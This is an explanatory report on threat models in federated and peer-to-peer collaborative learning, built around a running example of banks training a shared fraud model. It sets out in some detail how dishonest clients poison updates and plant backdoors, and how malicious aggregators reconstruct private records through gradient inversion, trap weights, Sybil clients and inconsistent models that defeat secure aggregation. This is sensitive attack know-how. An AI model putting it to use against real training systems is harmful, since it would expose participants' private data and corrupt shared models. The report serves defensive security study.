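# Threat models for collaborative learning in which peers act as clients, servers or aggregation committee members

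## Who takes part, what an attacker wants, and what it is assumed able to do

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model without putting their data in one place. Each party works out how its own records would change the model and sends out only that change, called an update. Someone then has to combine the updates. A threat model states which participants may be dishonest, what they want, and what they can see and do. Security claims in this field always depend on the threat model, because a protocol that protects data from a server that only reads its messages may fail completely if the server alters them.

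### One round of training

The best-known form is federated learning, in which a central server coordinates the work. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round of training into five steps. The server selects some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its own data, adjusting the parameters (the numbers that determine the model's predictions) to reduce its errors. The server collects and combines the resulting updates, and applies the combination to the shared model. Then the next round starts. If w is the list of parameters, and u₁ to uₙ are the updates from n clients, the simplest rule is a plain average:

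new w = old w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Many systems give more weight to clients with more data. Training on mobile phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices in each of 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone may take part only once. Training among organisations usually involves 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round, so a dishonest client has many chances to attack.

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a group of banks that want a better fraud detector. The banks may not be able to share customer records directly, and because they compete, a bank must be expected to break the rules when it would benefit. This report adapts that case as its running example, in which 100 banks train a fraud model together and a single attacker controls 10 of them, a corrupted fraction of 10%.

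In ordinary federated learning, the banks are clients and an outside company runs the server. Franzese and colleagues remove that company. Their participants are peers that can take either role, and in each round a randomly chosen subset of them, the aggregation committee, does the server's work. A corrupted bank can hold both roles in the same round, so an attacker can use the powers of both. All ten of the attacker's banks send updates, and those chosen for the committee also help combine everyone else's.

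### What a dishonest peer does in each role

Franzese and colleagues define misbehaviour by role. A malicious client may lower the quality of the model by sending a distorted update. They include accidental distortions, such as those caused by computation errors or a skewed local dataset. This seems right, since a bank that mislabels its fraud cases by accident can do the same damage as one that does so on purpose. A malicious client may also try to learn about other peers' data, for instance by pooling its record of the protocol's messages with those of other corrupted peers.

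A malicious server or committee member may reconstruct individual training examples from the updates, either by changing the model parameters it sends out so that the updates reveal more, or by colluding with other parties. It may also change the shared model directly by leaving out the updates of chosen clients, adding fake ones, or altering the result before sending it back.

Kairouz and colleagues take a wider view, listing four points of access for an attacker: the clients, the server, the models that engineers and analysts see, and the finished model once it is released to the public. They also state a difference that the role-based definition leaves implicit, which is that a client sees the model only in the rounds it joins, whereas the server sees messages from all clients in all rounds. But they leave the compromised aggregator out of their discussion of attacks on the model's performance,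 arguing that the problem looks similar in an ordinary datacentre. That is reasonable if one company owns the servers, but much less reasonable if the clients are ten banks and the aggregators are their rivals.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the official taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts with the attacker's aims, which are to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. It then lists the capabilities each attack needs, such as control over training data, control over the model, or the ability to send queries. It describes poisoning by compromised clients in federated learning, but its treatment of privacy for predictive models covers only leaks at deployment time. It therefore leaves out privacy attacks during training, such as a committee member recovering a customer's transactions from an update.

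None of the three lists replaces the others. The definition of Franzese and colleagues fits committees best because it includes what a peer gains by moving from one role to the other, but it covers only the training protocol. Cheating can also begin before training and continue after it. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) includes clients that exaggerate their capabilities to get selected, and participants that seek a larger reward by overstating the resources they used.

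### The assumptions behind a threat model

A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees, while a malicious party may do anything. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) applies both labels to servers and to clients, which gives four cases, and many protocols cover only some of them. *MedHE* (2025), a system for hospitals, assumes a semi-honest server and explicitly excludes clients that send poisoned updates. The labels can also overlap. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) allows for a client that follows the protocol to avoid detection while poisoning the model and spying on others.

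"Malicious" often has a narrower meaning in papers that present attacks. The server in *No More Guessing* (2026) changes the parameters it sends, and clients use them without checking, but it cannot alter the model's architecture and knows nothing about the data beyond the bounds on the input features. An attack is more worrying if it works under such restrictions, whereas a defence is better if it assumes fewer limits on the attacker.

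**The corrupted fraction.** *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small share of clients, such as 10%, and fewer than half of the aggregation committee's members are corrupt. Both limits must hold. The tolerable fraction also depends on what corrupted parties can do. If all 100 banks computed together over private channels, classical protocols would give perfect security against up to 49 semi-honest banks, but only 33 malicious ones. The combining rule adds its own limit. Franzese and colleagues note that the theory behind one such rule, centered clipping, allows for at most 15% malicious clients.

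A **static** attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an **adaptive** attacker can corrupt new ones as it runs. The difference is large for committees. If the ten corrupted banks are fixed beforehand, a random draw will usually put only a few of them on the committee, but an adaptive attacker can wait for the list of members and then bribe or hack those members. "Adaptive" also has other uses that do not require corrupting new parties. Kairouz and colleagues call an attacker's power to adjust the attack as training proceeds its adaptability, and Choi and colleagues use "adaptive attack" to mean one designed with knowledge of the defence.

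Corrupted participants are more dangerous when they collude, whether within a round or, as Kairouz and colleagues point out, across rounds, with earlier participants helping later ones. It is harder to decide whether to assume that the aggregator can collude with clients too. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) at first assumes it cannot, because large and heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers while clients may be anonymous individuals, but an appendix allows a semi-honest server to collude with all but one of the clients. The original reasoning does not apply to a committee of peers, whose members come from the same pool as the clients. Protocols with several servers also need an assumption about collusion. *PRoVeFL* (2026), for example, allows servers to collude and misbehave as long as at least one of them is honest.

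**Sybils.** In a Sybil attack, one attacker enters under many identities. If anyone could join the fraud project as a "bank", the attacker could register 80 fictitious ones, bringing its total to 90 of 180 participants without corrupting another institution. Checking banking licences would prevent this, but a server could still choose participants unfairly. Kairouz and colleagues warn that a malicious server can simulate large numbers of clients or preferentially select those already compromised. A bound on the corrupted fraction of the whole population is then a poor guide to the fraction in the round.

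**Knowledge.** In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model. In a white-box attack, it knows the system's internals, but definitions of this vary. Kairouz and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can inspect the current parameters, as clients in federated learning normally can. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data. By NIST's standard, a corrupted bank is a gray-box attacker because it has the model but not the other banks' records. Choi and colleagues assume a similar attacker, which knows the protocol and its parameters but not the honest clients' data, updates or local randomness.

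Cryptographers call an attacker *rushing* if it can read the honest parties' messages in a round before sending its own. Suppose the banks fill a committee seat by each announcing a number from 0 to 99, and the remainder when the total is divided by 100 determines the winner. The bank that announces last can choose its number to seat whomever it likes. To prevent this, every bank usually first publishes a commitment, which hides its number but stops the bank from changing it later. The banks reveal their numbers only after all the commitments are published. Rushing also helps with poisoning, because an attacker that has seen the honest updates can give its own a similar size and spread, which makes them hard to detect.

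### Four guarantees

Against an attacker so described, a protocol may promise four things.

*Confidentiality of updates* means that no peer learns anything about another's update beyond what it can infer from the combined result. This definition still allows an update to be fully exposed when there are only two clients, because each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

*Correct aggregation* means that the result is what the agreed rule produces from the updates the clients submitted, whether or not those updates were any good.

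*Robustness to poisoning* means that training still yields an accurate model when some clients submit harmful updates. Suppose 90 honest banks each want to raise a parameter by 1. If ten corrupted banks each send −9, the total is 90 − 90 = 0, so the parameter doesn't change. This attack works even if an honest server computes the average correctly and in complete secrecy. Robustness therefore requires a better rule for combining updates, and Franzese and colleagues state that their protocol inherits this guarantee from whichever rule it runs.

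*Completion of the round* means that the honest peers get a result. Franzese and colleagues do not list this as a separate guarantee. Their fourth guarantee, malicious security, is that the other three hold even when corrupted peers deviate from the protocol. Cryptographers do treat completion separately from privacy, and *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) gives output guarantees their own heading. Many protocols offer only *security with abort*. Choi and colleagues, for example, promise a correct aggregate if the protocol finishes, but the attacker may be able to stop it from finishing. *PRoVeFL* likewise notes that a server which drops updates might leave the clients without a global model. Honest failures also matter, since in phone-based training 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out.

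Completion differs from what NIST calls availability. NIST's availability attacks include poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy. This report calls that a failure of robustness, since the round may still have completed without trouble.

### Four tools

**Secure aggregation** lets a server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. A common method adds random masks that cancel in the sum. Banks A and B agree on a secret random number r, A sends its update plus r, and B sends its update minus r, so r disappears when the server adds the two. If every pair of banks does this, each message looks random on its own, but the total is correct. The protection weakens as more banks collude with the server. A server colluding with the ten corrupted banks can subtract their updates and learn the sum of the other 90, and with 99 colluding banks it would learn the remaining bank's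 update exactly. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to spot a poisoned one.

**Secret sharing** splits a value into pieces that reveal it only in combination. Suppose a bank wants to share the number 42 among three parties, counting modulo 101. It picks two pieces at random, 17 and 88, and computes the third as 38, because 17 + 88 + 38 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. Anyone holding only two pieces learns nothing about the secret, since each possible third piece would give a different answer and all are equally likely. The parties can also add pieces of different secrets. If a second bank shares 25 as 60, 9 and 57, the three parties add the pieces they hold and get 77, 97 and 95. These sum to 269, which is 67 modulo 101, or 42 + 25, and none of the three has seen either bank's number. This scheme needs all three parties, so any one of them can block the result by dropping out. Franzese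 and colleagues instead use Shamir's scheme, which sets a threshold t such that any t parties learn nothing and any t + 1 can recover the secret. They use a *verifiable* form of it, which also guards against false pieces.

**Secure multi-party computation** generalises this from sums to any function. The parties agree on a function, each supplies a private input, and they learn only the output. With secret-shared inputs, each party can do additions on its own, as above, but multiplying two shared values takes extra work and usually messages between the parties. A complex combining rule can therefore require far more computation and communication than a plain sum. Researchers have known for decades that any function can be computed this way, even with malicious participants, but general-purpose protocols are often too slow to use. Secure multi-party computation also does not provide robustness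 by itself, because participants can still supply false inputs.

**Differential privacy** limits what the output reveals, which the other three tools leave alone. Let D and D′ be two collections of training data that differ only in whether one client's records are included. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

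P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, no outcome becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely because one bank took part. A server can achieve this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the total, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The protection depends on the parameters, and ε can be large in practice. NIST reports that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, for which the factor e^ε is over 300 million. Franzese and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work and accept that their protocol does not prevent leaks through the finished model.

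## Clients that send poisoned updates

Suppose two honest banks send updates of 2 and 4 for one parameter of the fraud model, and a corrupted third bank wants the average to be 10. It sends 24, because (2 + 4 + 24) / 3 = 10. In general, if the other banks send u₁ to uₙ₋₁ and the attacker's target is T, it sends

uₙ = n·T − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁)

and the average comes out at exactly T. The attacker can do this for every parameter at once, so it can choose the entire result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same holds for any weighted average in which every sender has some weight. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.) Giving a distrusted bank a tenth of its usual weight only means that it has to exaggerate ten times as much.

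An attacker must know the other clients' updates to control the model exactly. Without them, it can still destroy the model by multiplying a harmful update by something like 10²⁰, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) do in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Any check on the size of updates would catch this, so most research concerns attacks that are harder to detect.

### What poisoning is for

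An **untargeted** attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A **backdoor** makes the model give the attacker's answer on inputs with a chosen feature and does not change its other answers. In the fraud model, the feature might be a payment of exactly 731.13, which the model then always classifies as legitimate.

Researchers disagree about which matters more. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calls attacks on accuracy "not very interesting", because the server will notice them and respond. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a fall from 85% to around 80% is hard to notice when nobody knows what a clean model would have scored. Their reply seems right for the banks, which have no public benchmark for their own fraud cases. A bank could compare the shared model with one it trained alone, but that would reveal only large losses.

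An attacker can poison an update in two ways. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the training records, for instance by relabelling fraud as legitimate, and lets the normal software compute the update. In *model poisoning*, the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom, because no set of records could produce some of the updates an attacker might want, but it requires control of the client's software.

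A rule for combining updates doesn't need to distinguish deliberate poisoning from honest error, because it limits the influence of both. The difference matters when participants face penalties, since excluding an honest participant also removes its data. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), a defence for networks of hospitals, reserves permanent exclusion for provable misconduct and only suspends participants whose updates look statistically odd.

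### Attacks designed to pass as normal

Honest updates differ from each other because each client trains on different records. Baruch and colleagues hide their attack in that variation. For each parameter j, let μⱼ be the mean of the honest updates and σⱼ their standard deviation. Every corrupted client sends

pⱼ = μⱼ + z·σⱼ

where z is small enough that some honest clients lie further out. Their example has 24 corrupted workers out of 50. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers beyond its own value to make that value the median. They look up the point below which 48/50 of a normal distribution lies and get z = 1.75. This looks slightly too high, since only the 26 honest workers can lie further out, and requiring two of those 26 gives about 1.43. For ten corrupted banks out of 100, the attacker would need 41 of the 90 honest banks on its side, and z falls to about 0.11.

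A shift that small does little in one round, but the attacker can repeat it in the same direction every round. In their experiments, making 20% of workers malicious was enough to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. They also planted backdoors by searching within the permitted range for parameter values that produce the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs.

**Inner-product manipulation** reverses the direction of training. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, have every corrupted client send

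u = −ε·g

where g is the mean of the honest updates and ε is a positive number. Training makes progress only if the combined update points broadly the same way as g, meaning that their inner product is positive. Under a plain average, ten corrupted banks out of 100 cancel out the honest ones at ε = 9, as in the earlier example, and reverse the result above that.

Robust rules usually guarantee that the result will lie within some distance of g. Xie and colleagues point out that this is not enough late in training, when g is close to zero and a small error can flip the sign of the result. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Their theorems and main demonstration assume that the attacker controls nearly half the workers (11 or 12 out of 25 in the demonstration),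 so they provide little evidence about a group in which it controls 10%.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks as the honest mean g plus ζ times an attack vector, which is −σ in the first attack and −g in the second. With ζ = 1.1, a client using the second attack sends −0.1g.

### Robust aggregation rules

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. If two clients send 2 and 4 and an attacker sends 24, it returns 4, and it would still return 4 if the attacker sent 24,000. The **trimmed mean** discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

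**Krum** scores each whole update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of attackers Krum is meant to withstand, and returns the update with the lowest score. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and two attackers both send 30. Each score then covers three neighbours. The update 3 has the lowest score, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while each 30 scores 0 + 484 + 625 = 1,109. Krum therefore returns 3, whereas the average would be about 11.6. The score must cover only near neighbours because, if it covered all the updates, some attackers could send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and another could send that centre and have it selected. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

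**Centered clipping** keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. It starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and replaces each update u with

v + min(1, τ/‖u − v‖)·(u − v)

before averaging, where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two and τ is the clipping radius. With v = 3 and τ = 2, the updates 2 and 4 stay as they are, 24 becomes 5, and the average is about 3.7. One client out of n can therefore pull the result at most τ/n away from the reference point.

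| Rule | Corrupted share tolerated in theory | Out of 100 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | less than half | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | the share trimmed from each end, less than half | up to 49 |
| Krum | f such that 2f + 2 < n | 48 |

These limits come with different guarantees. With 49 attackers, the median still lies between the lowest and highest honest values, but the example in *Fall of Empires* shows that it can have the wrong sign. Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true gradient, a condition that becomes harder to meet as training converges.

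Robust aggregation rules can also fail without any attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained models on handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median and Krum learned the two most common classes and ignored the other eight, because updates from the rare classes looked like outliers. Such rules seem a bad fit for fraud detection, because if only three banks have seen a type of fraud, their updates would also look like outliers.

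Karimireddy and colleagues proved a further limit on rules that use only the current round's updates, such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. On some problems, the remaining error is at least proportional to the corrupted fraction times the variance of honest updates, however long training runs. An attacker can cause this error by repeating a small shift of the kind Baruch and colleagues use. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *momentum*, in which each client sends a running average of its recent updates. Averaging partly cancels the random variation between honest clients, so a persistent shift is harder to hide. This works only if the same clients keep returning and the corrupted ones stay the same, so it suits 100 registered banks much better than phones that may take part only once.

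### How an attacker's role changes what it knows

An ordinary client sees its own data and each new global model. Under a plain average, it can subtract the old model from the new one to get the last round's average update, then multiply by the number of clients to get the sum. If updates change slowly, an attacker can use that sum in place of the current round's. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, cite earlier results in which this approximation weakened the attack only slightly.

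If a corrupted bank is the server or a committee member and receives updates in readable form, the attacker can calculate its poisoned updates from everyone else's exact updates, provided that its banks can still send theirs. *PoCQ* prevents this by making every participant commit to its update before anyone discloses theirs, but the attacker can still study the disclosed updates to prepare for the next round. If the committee works only on secret shares, a minority of corrupted members learns no more about the updates than an ordinary client.

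Abed and colleagues call an attack *blind* if it ignores other participants' updates, as when a client adds random noise or reverses every sign, and *informed* if it uses them to stay within the normal range. They class "A Little Is Enough" as informed and argue that such attacks need a full view of the round, which their small committees do not give anyone. That claim is too strong, because Baruch and colleagues designed the attack to work from the corrupted workers' own data. The attacker computes honest updates on that data and uses them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ.

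But the estimate is rough when the attacker controls few clients. The mean of ten banks' updates typically misses the true mean by about σ/√10, or 0.32 standard deviations, even if all the banks have similar data. That is roughly three times the shift of 0.11 that the attacker wants to hide. Access to the committee's view therefore lets an attacker with ten banks estimate the mean more precisely than it could from their updates alone.

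The evaluation of *PoCQ* uses medical images, two blind attacks and three informed ones. *PoCQ*'s average detection precision (the share of flagged updates that really are poisoned) was 49% higher than that of the best earlier framework in which peers judge updates when participants' data differed, and 206% higher when their data were alike. These are relative gains, so they do not show how many honest participants would still be flagged.

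A restricted view also handicaps the defenders. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) studies peers that score each neighbour by how far its update lies from the median of those received. If most of a peer's neighbours collude and send nearly identical poisoned updates, they control that median and earn high trust. In the proposed defence, a peer suspects a coalition when its neighbours agree closely, most of them have high scores, and its own model still performs badly. The simulations ran 200 rounds of digit recognition with 50 peers, each with about four neighbours, and varied the number of corrupted neighbours from one to all. A backdoor could evade this defence because it need not make the peer's model perform badly on its own data.

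### How many corrupted participants are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that research on untargeted poisoning typically assumes 20% to 50% of clients are corrupted. For Google's phone keyboard, corrupting a quarter of clients would mean corrupting 250 million devices. They estimate that in large deployments an attacker could plausibly corrupt at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and keeping access.

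At these levels, even a plain average often lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, however, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the plain average as highly robust. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients corrupted, robust rules kept the accuracy loss below one percentage point in most settings, and capping the size of each update worked about as well as the rules that need more computation.

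This resilience comes mainly from sampling. In the handwriting task with 34,000 clients, 0.01% is three or four clients. The server draws 50 clients per round, so only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. The 100 banks have no such protection because all of them take part in every round. Small groups also cannot have such tiny corrupted fractions. One dishonest bank among ten is 10% and three are 30%, so the 10% to 30% that studies of small peer groups often assume is just a few bad participants.

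Shejwalkar and colleagues call model poisoning by banks impractical because banks have contracts and professionally maintained software. They argue that an attack would require several banks to collude or one to risk prosecution for hacking. They did not test this claim, as their experiments on groups of organisations cover only customers who feed bad data to their banks. Franzese and colleagues assume the opposite about competing banks.

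Contracts probably deter crude sabotage, but not breaches that no one can detect. *Back to the Drawing Board* itself argues that small losses of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time and could benefit a competitor. It also excludes attackers with inside access to an app, because they would probably control the server too. A protocol in which corrupted peers can serve as aggregators has to handle such attackers. For the banks, 10% is therefore a sensible planning assumption, though it would be far too pessimistic for a phone keyboard.

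### Does robustness prevent learning?

Raynal and Troncoso argue that the usual robust rules either fail to identify malicious updates or stop participants from learning from each other. They treat two kinds of rule separately.

Under distance-based rules, such as Krum and clipping, a participant evaluates each update by its distance from a reference point. If a participant could choose the reference and threshold so well that it accepted every good update and rejected every bad one, it could search through possible updates, keep those that passed, and build a good model alone. Any participant that has something to learn from others therefore has an imperfect filter, which makes attacks possible.

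Behaviour-based rules test how an update affects the model's performance on some data. Banks with poor data gain the most from collaboration but are the worst at running this test. A bank with representative data can run it well, but could also train a good model alone. In an experiment with ten honest participants, a participant with 10% of the training data accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under one rule and 36.9% under another.

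Another experiment tested attacks on three distance-based rules: Multi-Krum, a cap on update size, and a version of clipping in which each peer uses its own update as the reference. Two of 20 participants tried to replace the model with one whose parameters were all zero. When participants held different kinds of data, nobody learned and the model moved towards the attacker's target. When their data were alike, they learned, and the attack advanced more slowly. For the clipping rule, a radius of 0.5 blocked both learning and the attack during 50 passes through the data, while a radius of 5 allowed both.

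In a test on diabetes records with two attackers among ten participants, all three rules produced models that never diagnosed diabetes. The error rate was still only 32%, because most people in the test data did not have the disease. A test on steering a car is less convincing, because the original work trained its model for ten times as long. With one attacker among 11 participants, the error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original work.

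The theorem on distance-based rules supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. It concerns perfect filtering, but a robust rule can be useful without filtering perfectly. The proof also assumes that the participant has as much computing time as it needs to search for good updates. In practice, recognising a good update can be far easier than finding one, so a bank with an excellent filter might still benefit greatly from other banks' work.

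Bounded harm is a third possibility. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied m machines with n records each, a fraction α of them corrupted, where all the records come from the same source. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, they showed that the trimmed mean achieves an error of roughly

(α + 1/√m) / √n

and that no method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A bank training alone would have an error of roughly 1/√n. With 100 banks and 10% corrupted, the formula gives (0.1 + 0.1)/√n, about a fifth of that. The attackers double the error that collaboration would otherwise have had, but the honest banks still gain a lot by taking part. The formula leaves out the effect of the number of parameters, which may be large for a neural network.

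The rules used in the experiments, as Raynal and Troncoso define them, also keep no record of earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved that such rules can retain an error indefinitely, and had proposed momentum as a remedy. The results are therefore good evidence against three popular rules, especially when participants' data differ, but they do not show that every robust rule must fail.

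The objection is stronger for backdoors. A limit on average error does little to protect someone whose payments are among the few that the model gets wrong, and Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors without hurting accuracy on the main task. Karimireddy and colleagues exclude backdoors from their guarantee. They also describe handling differences between clients' data, which make such attacks easier, as an open problem.

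## Aggregators that reconstruct training data from updates

A client computes its update from its own records, so an aggregator that can read the update can sometimes reconstruct those records. Researchers call this gradient inversion because the simplest update is a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would change if that parameter increased slightly.

### The exact case

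Suppose the fraud model starts with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every feature of a payment. For a payment with two features, a neuron computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is its bias. Raising b by a small amount raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for b equals the gradient for y. Raising w₁ has x₁ times that effect, so the gradient for w₁ is x₁ times the gradient for b. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

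x₁ = (gradient for w₁) / (gradient for b)

If the payment is (3, 5) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0. An aggregator that sees these three numbers can recover the payment by computing 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 1.0/0.2 = 5. The method works for any number of features if the bias gradient isn't zero.

Clients usually train on batches, which obscures the individual examples. Suppose the batch also contains the payment (1, 9), with a bias gradient of 0.3. The bias gradients now add up to 0.5 and the weight gradients to 0.9 and 3.7, so the division gives (1.8, 7.4), a weighted average of the two payments.

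Some records can still be recovered exactly. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If y is negative for a record, that record adds nothing to the neuron's gradients. A neuron whose y is positive for the payment (3, 5) but negative for (1, 9) therefore still reveals (3, 5) exactly. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, measured how often this happens by chance. With random starting parameters, 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 records, an aggregator could recover 6% to 26% of the records, depending on the dataset.

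### Searching for data that fit

If no neuron isolates a record, the aggregator can search for one that would explain the update. In a method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019, it starts with a random record x̂ and label ŷ, and computes the gradient that the model would produce for them. It then adjusts both to reduce

‖∇L(x̂, ŷ) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the client sent and L is the model's error. It repeats this until the two gradients nearly match. A semi-honest server can do all of this, since it already has the model and the gradient. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues changed the comparison so that it ignores the overall size of the gradients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, credit this work with extending the attack to standard deep image networks and more realistic batch sizes.

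However, the search often fails. Different batches can produce almost the same gradient, and different random starts can lead to different reconstructions. The search is also slow. When Boenisch and colleagues ran the 2020 attack, reconstructing one small photograph took about an hour. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best attack of the time recovered 28% of the images in a batch of 48, by a generous measure of success.

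Later attacks narrow the search by favouring natural-looking images or by using generative models to propose candidates. Both methods can add plausible details that were never in the data. Tabular records such as payments have less predictable structure than photographs, so there is less to guide the search. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reconstructed data that match the gradient but break the rules of the environment that produced the original data. A reconstructed payment history might likewise match the gradient but contain balances that don't add up.

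### Parameters chosen to leak

A malicious server can make exact leaks much more common by choosing the parameters it sends out. Boenisch and colleagues call their version *trap weights*. In each neuron, a random half of the weights are negative and the other half are positive but slightly smaller in magnitude. With weights −1, −1, 0.9 and 0.9, a record whose four features are all 0.5 gives −0.1, so the neuron stays off. The record (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7) gives 0.67 and turns it on. Most records leave a given neuron off, so it often responds to only one record in a batch, and different neurons respond to different records.

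These are the shares of a batch of 100 that Boenisch and colleagues recovered without any error:

| Data | Random parameters, 1,000 neurons | Trap weights, 1,000 neurons | Trap weights, 3,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | 54% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 26% | 54% | 71% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 22% | 46% | 58% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25% | 65% | not reported |

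A server using trap weights recovered every film review from batches of 20 but only about a quarter from batches of 200, so a server that can tell clients to use small batches can recover a much larger share of their data. Training for longer before sending the update did not protect clients with fully connected networks. For CIFAR-10 and batches of ten, recovery was 58% after one pass through the local data and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, reconstructions got worse with each pass.

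When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of digits, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. Fowl and colleagues designed an attack that can work despite averaging on a much larger scale. In this attack, all the neurons in one layer measure the same quantity, such as the amount of a payment, but each has a different threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to payments above 200 and another to payments above 300. If the next layer treats the two neurons alike, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's cancels the contribution of every payment above 300. If only one payment lies between 200 and 300, dividing the remaining weight gradients by the remaining bias gradient reveals all of that payment's features.

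Fowl and colleagues used 128 such intervals to recover most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, and a single narrow interval to recover one photograph from an average over 16,384. Larger batches don't prevent this, because the server can narrow the interval to match. If each of n records has a 1/n chance of falling inside the interval, exactly one will fall inside about 37% of the time, however large n is. Fowl and colleagues give a more cautious figure of one leak in every four batches. A large batch therefore protects most records but cannot guarantee that any particular one is safe.

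Boenisch and colleagues object that a layer of neurons with identical weights is easy to detect, but Fowl and colleagues suggest disguising it by shuffling the neurons and adding random ones. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that a server would know enough about the data to set the thresholds, but Fowl and colleagues point out that it needs to know the distribution of only one quantity. Neither objection should reassure the banks much. Models for tabular data often contain fully connected layers already, so the server may only need to change parameters, and a rival bank knows roughly how payment amounts are distributed.

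### Getting around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the threshold attack can work on their sum. The server sends every bank the same rigged model and recovers a payment record from the summed updates. The attack doesn't show which bank the record came from, although details in the record may identify the bank. The photograph that Fowl and colleagues recovered from a set of 16,384 showed a car's licence plate, and a payment record might contain an account number.

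A server can also target a particular client. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server fills a training round with one target and many Sybils, which are fake clients it controls. The server knows the Sybils' updates, so it can subtract them from the sum and be left with the target's. Requiring each participant to prove that it computed its update correctly would not help, because the server would know the Sybils' correct updates too. In an experiment, Google researchers added 189 Sybil devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard, showing that adding Sybils is practical.

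The attack weakens as more honest clients join. In rounds of 50 participants with 20 images each, the server recovered 87% of the target's images when everyone else was a Sybil (the paper's text says 95%). It recovered 40% with ten honest participants (including the target), 13% with 30, and none with 40. A server colluding with ten of the 100 banks would probably get little from this attack unless it could invent many more banks. But it can train honestly in most rounds, attack in the others, and still deliver a good model.

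In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends the normal model to the target and a different one to every other client. It needs no Sybils or accomplices. The neurons in the second model have zero weights and biases of zero or below, so they never activate and their gradients are zero whatever the data. With 100 banks, 99 return zero gradients and the sum is the target's update, usually except for the last layer's bias, which is a tiny part of the model. If clients send their new parameters instead of gradients, the 99 banks return the second model's parameters unchanged and the server subtracts them. The server can then apply any inversion method to what is left.

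The attack works for any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect. Security proofs for secure aggregation assume that the attacker cannot influence the honest parties' inputs. This assumption fails in federated learning because clients compute their inputs from a model that the server gives them, so a malicious server can influence those inputs.

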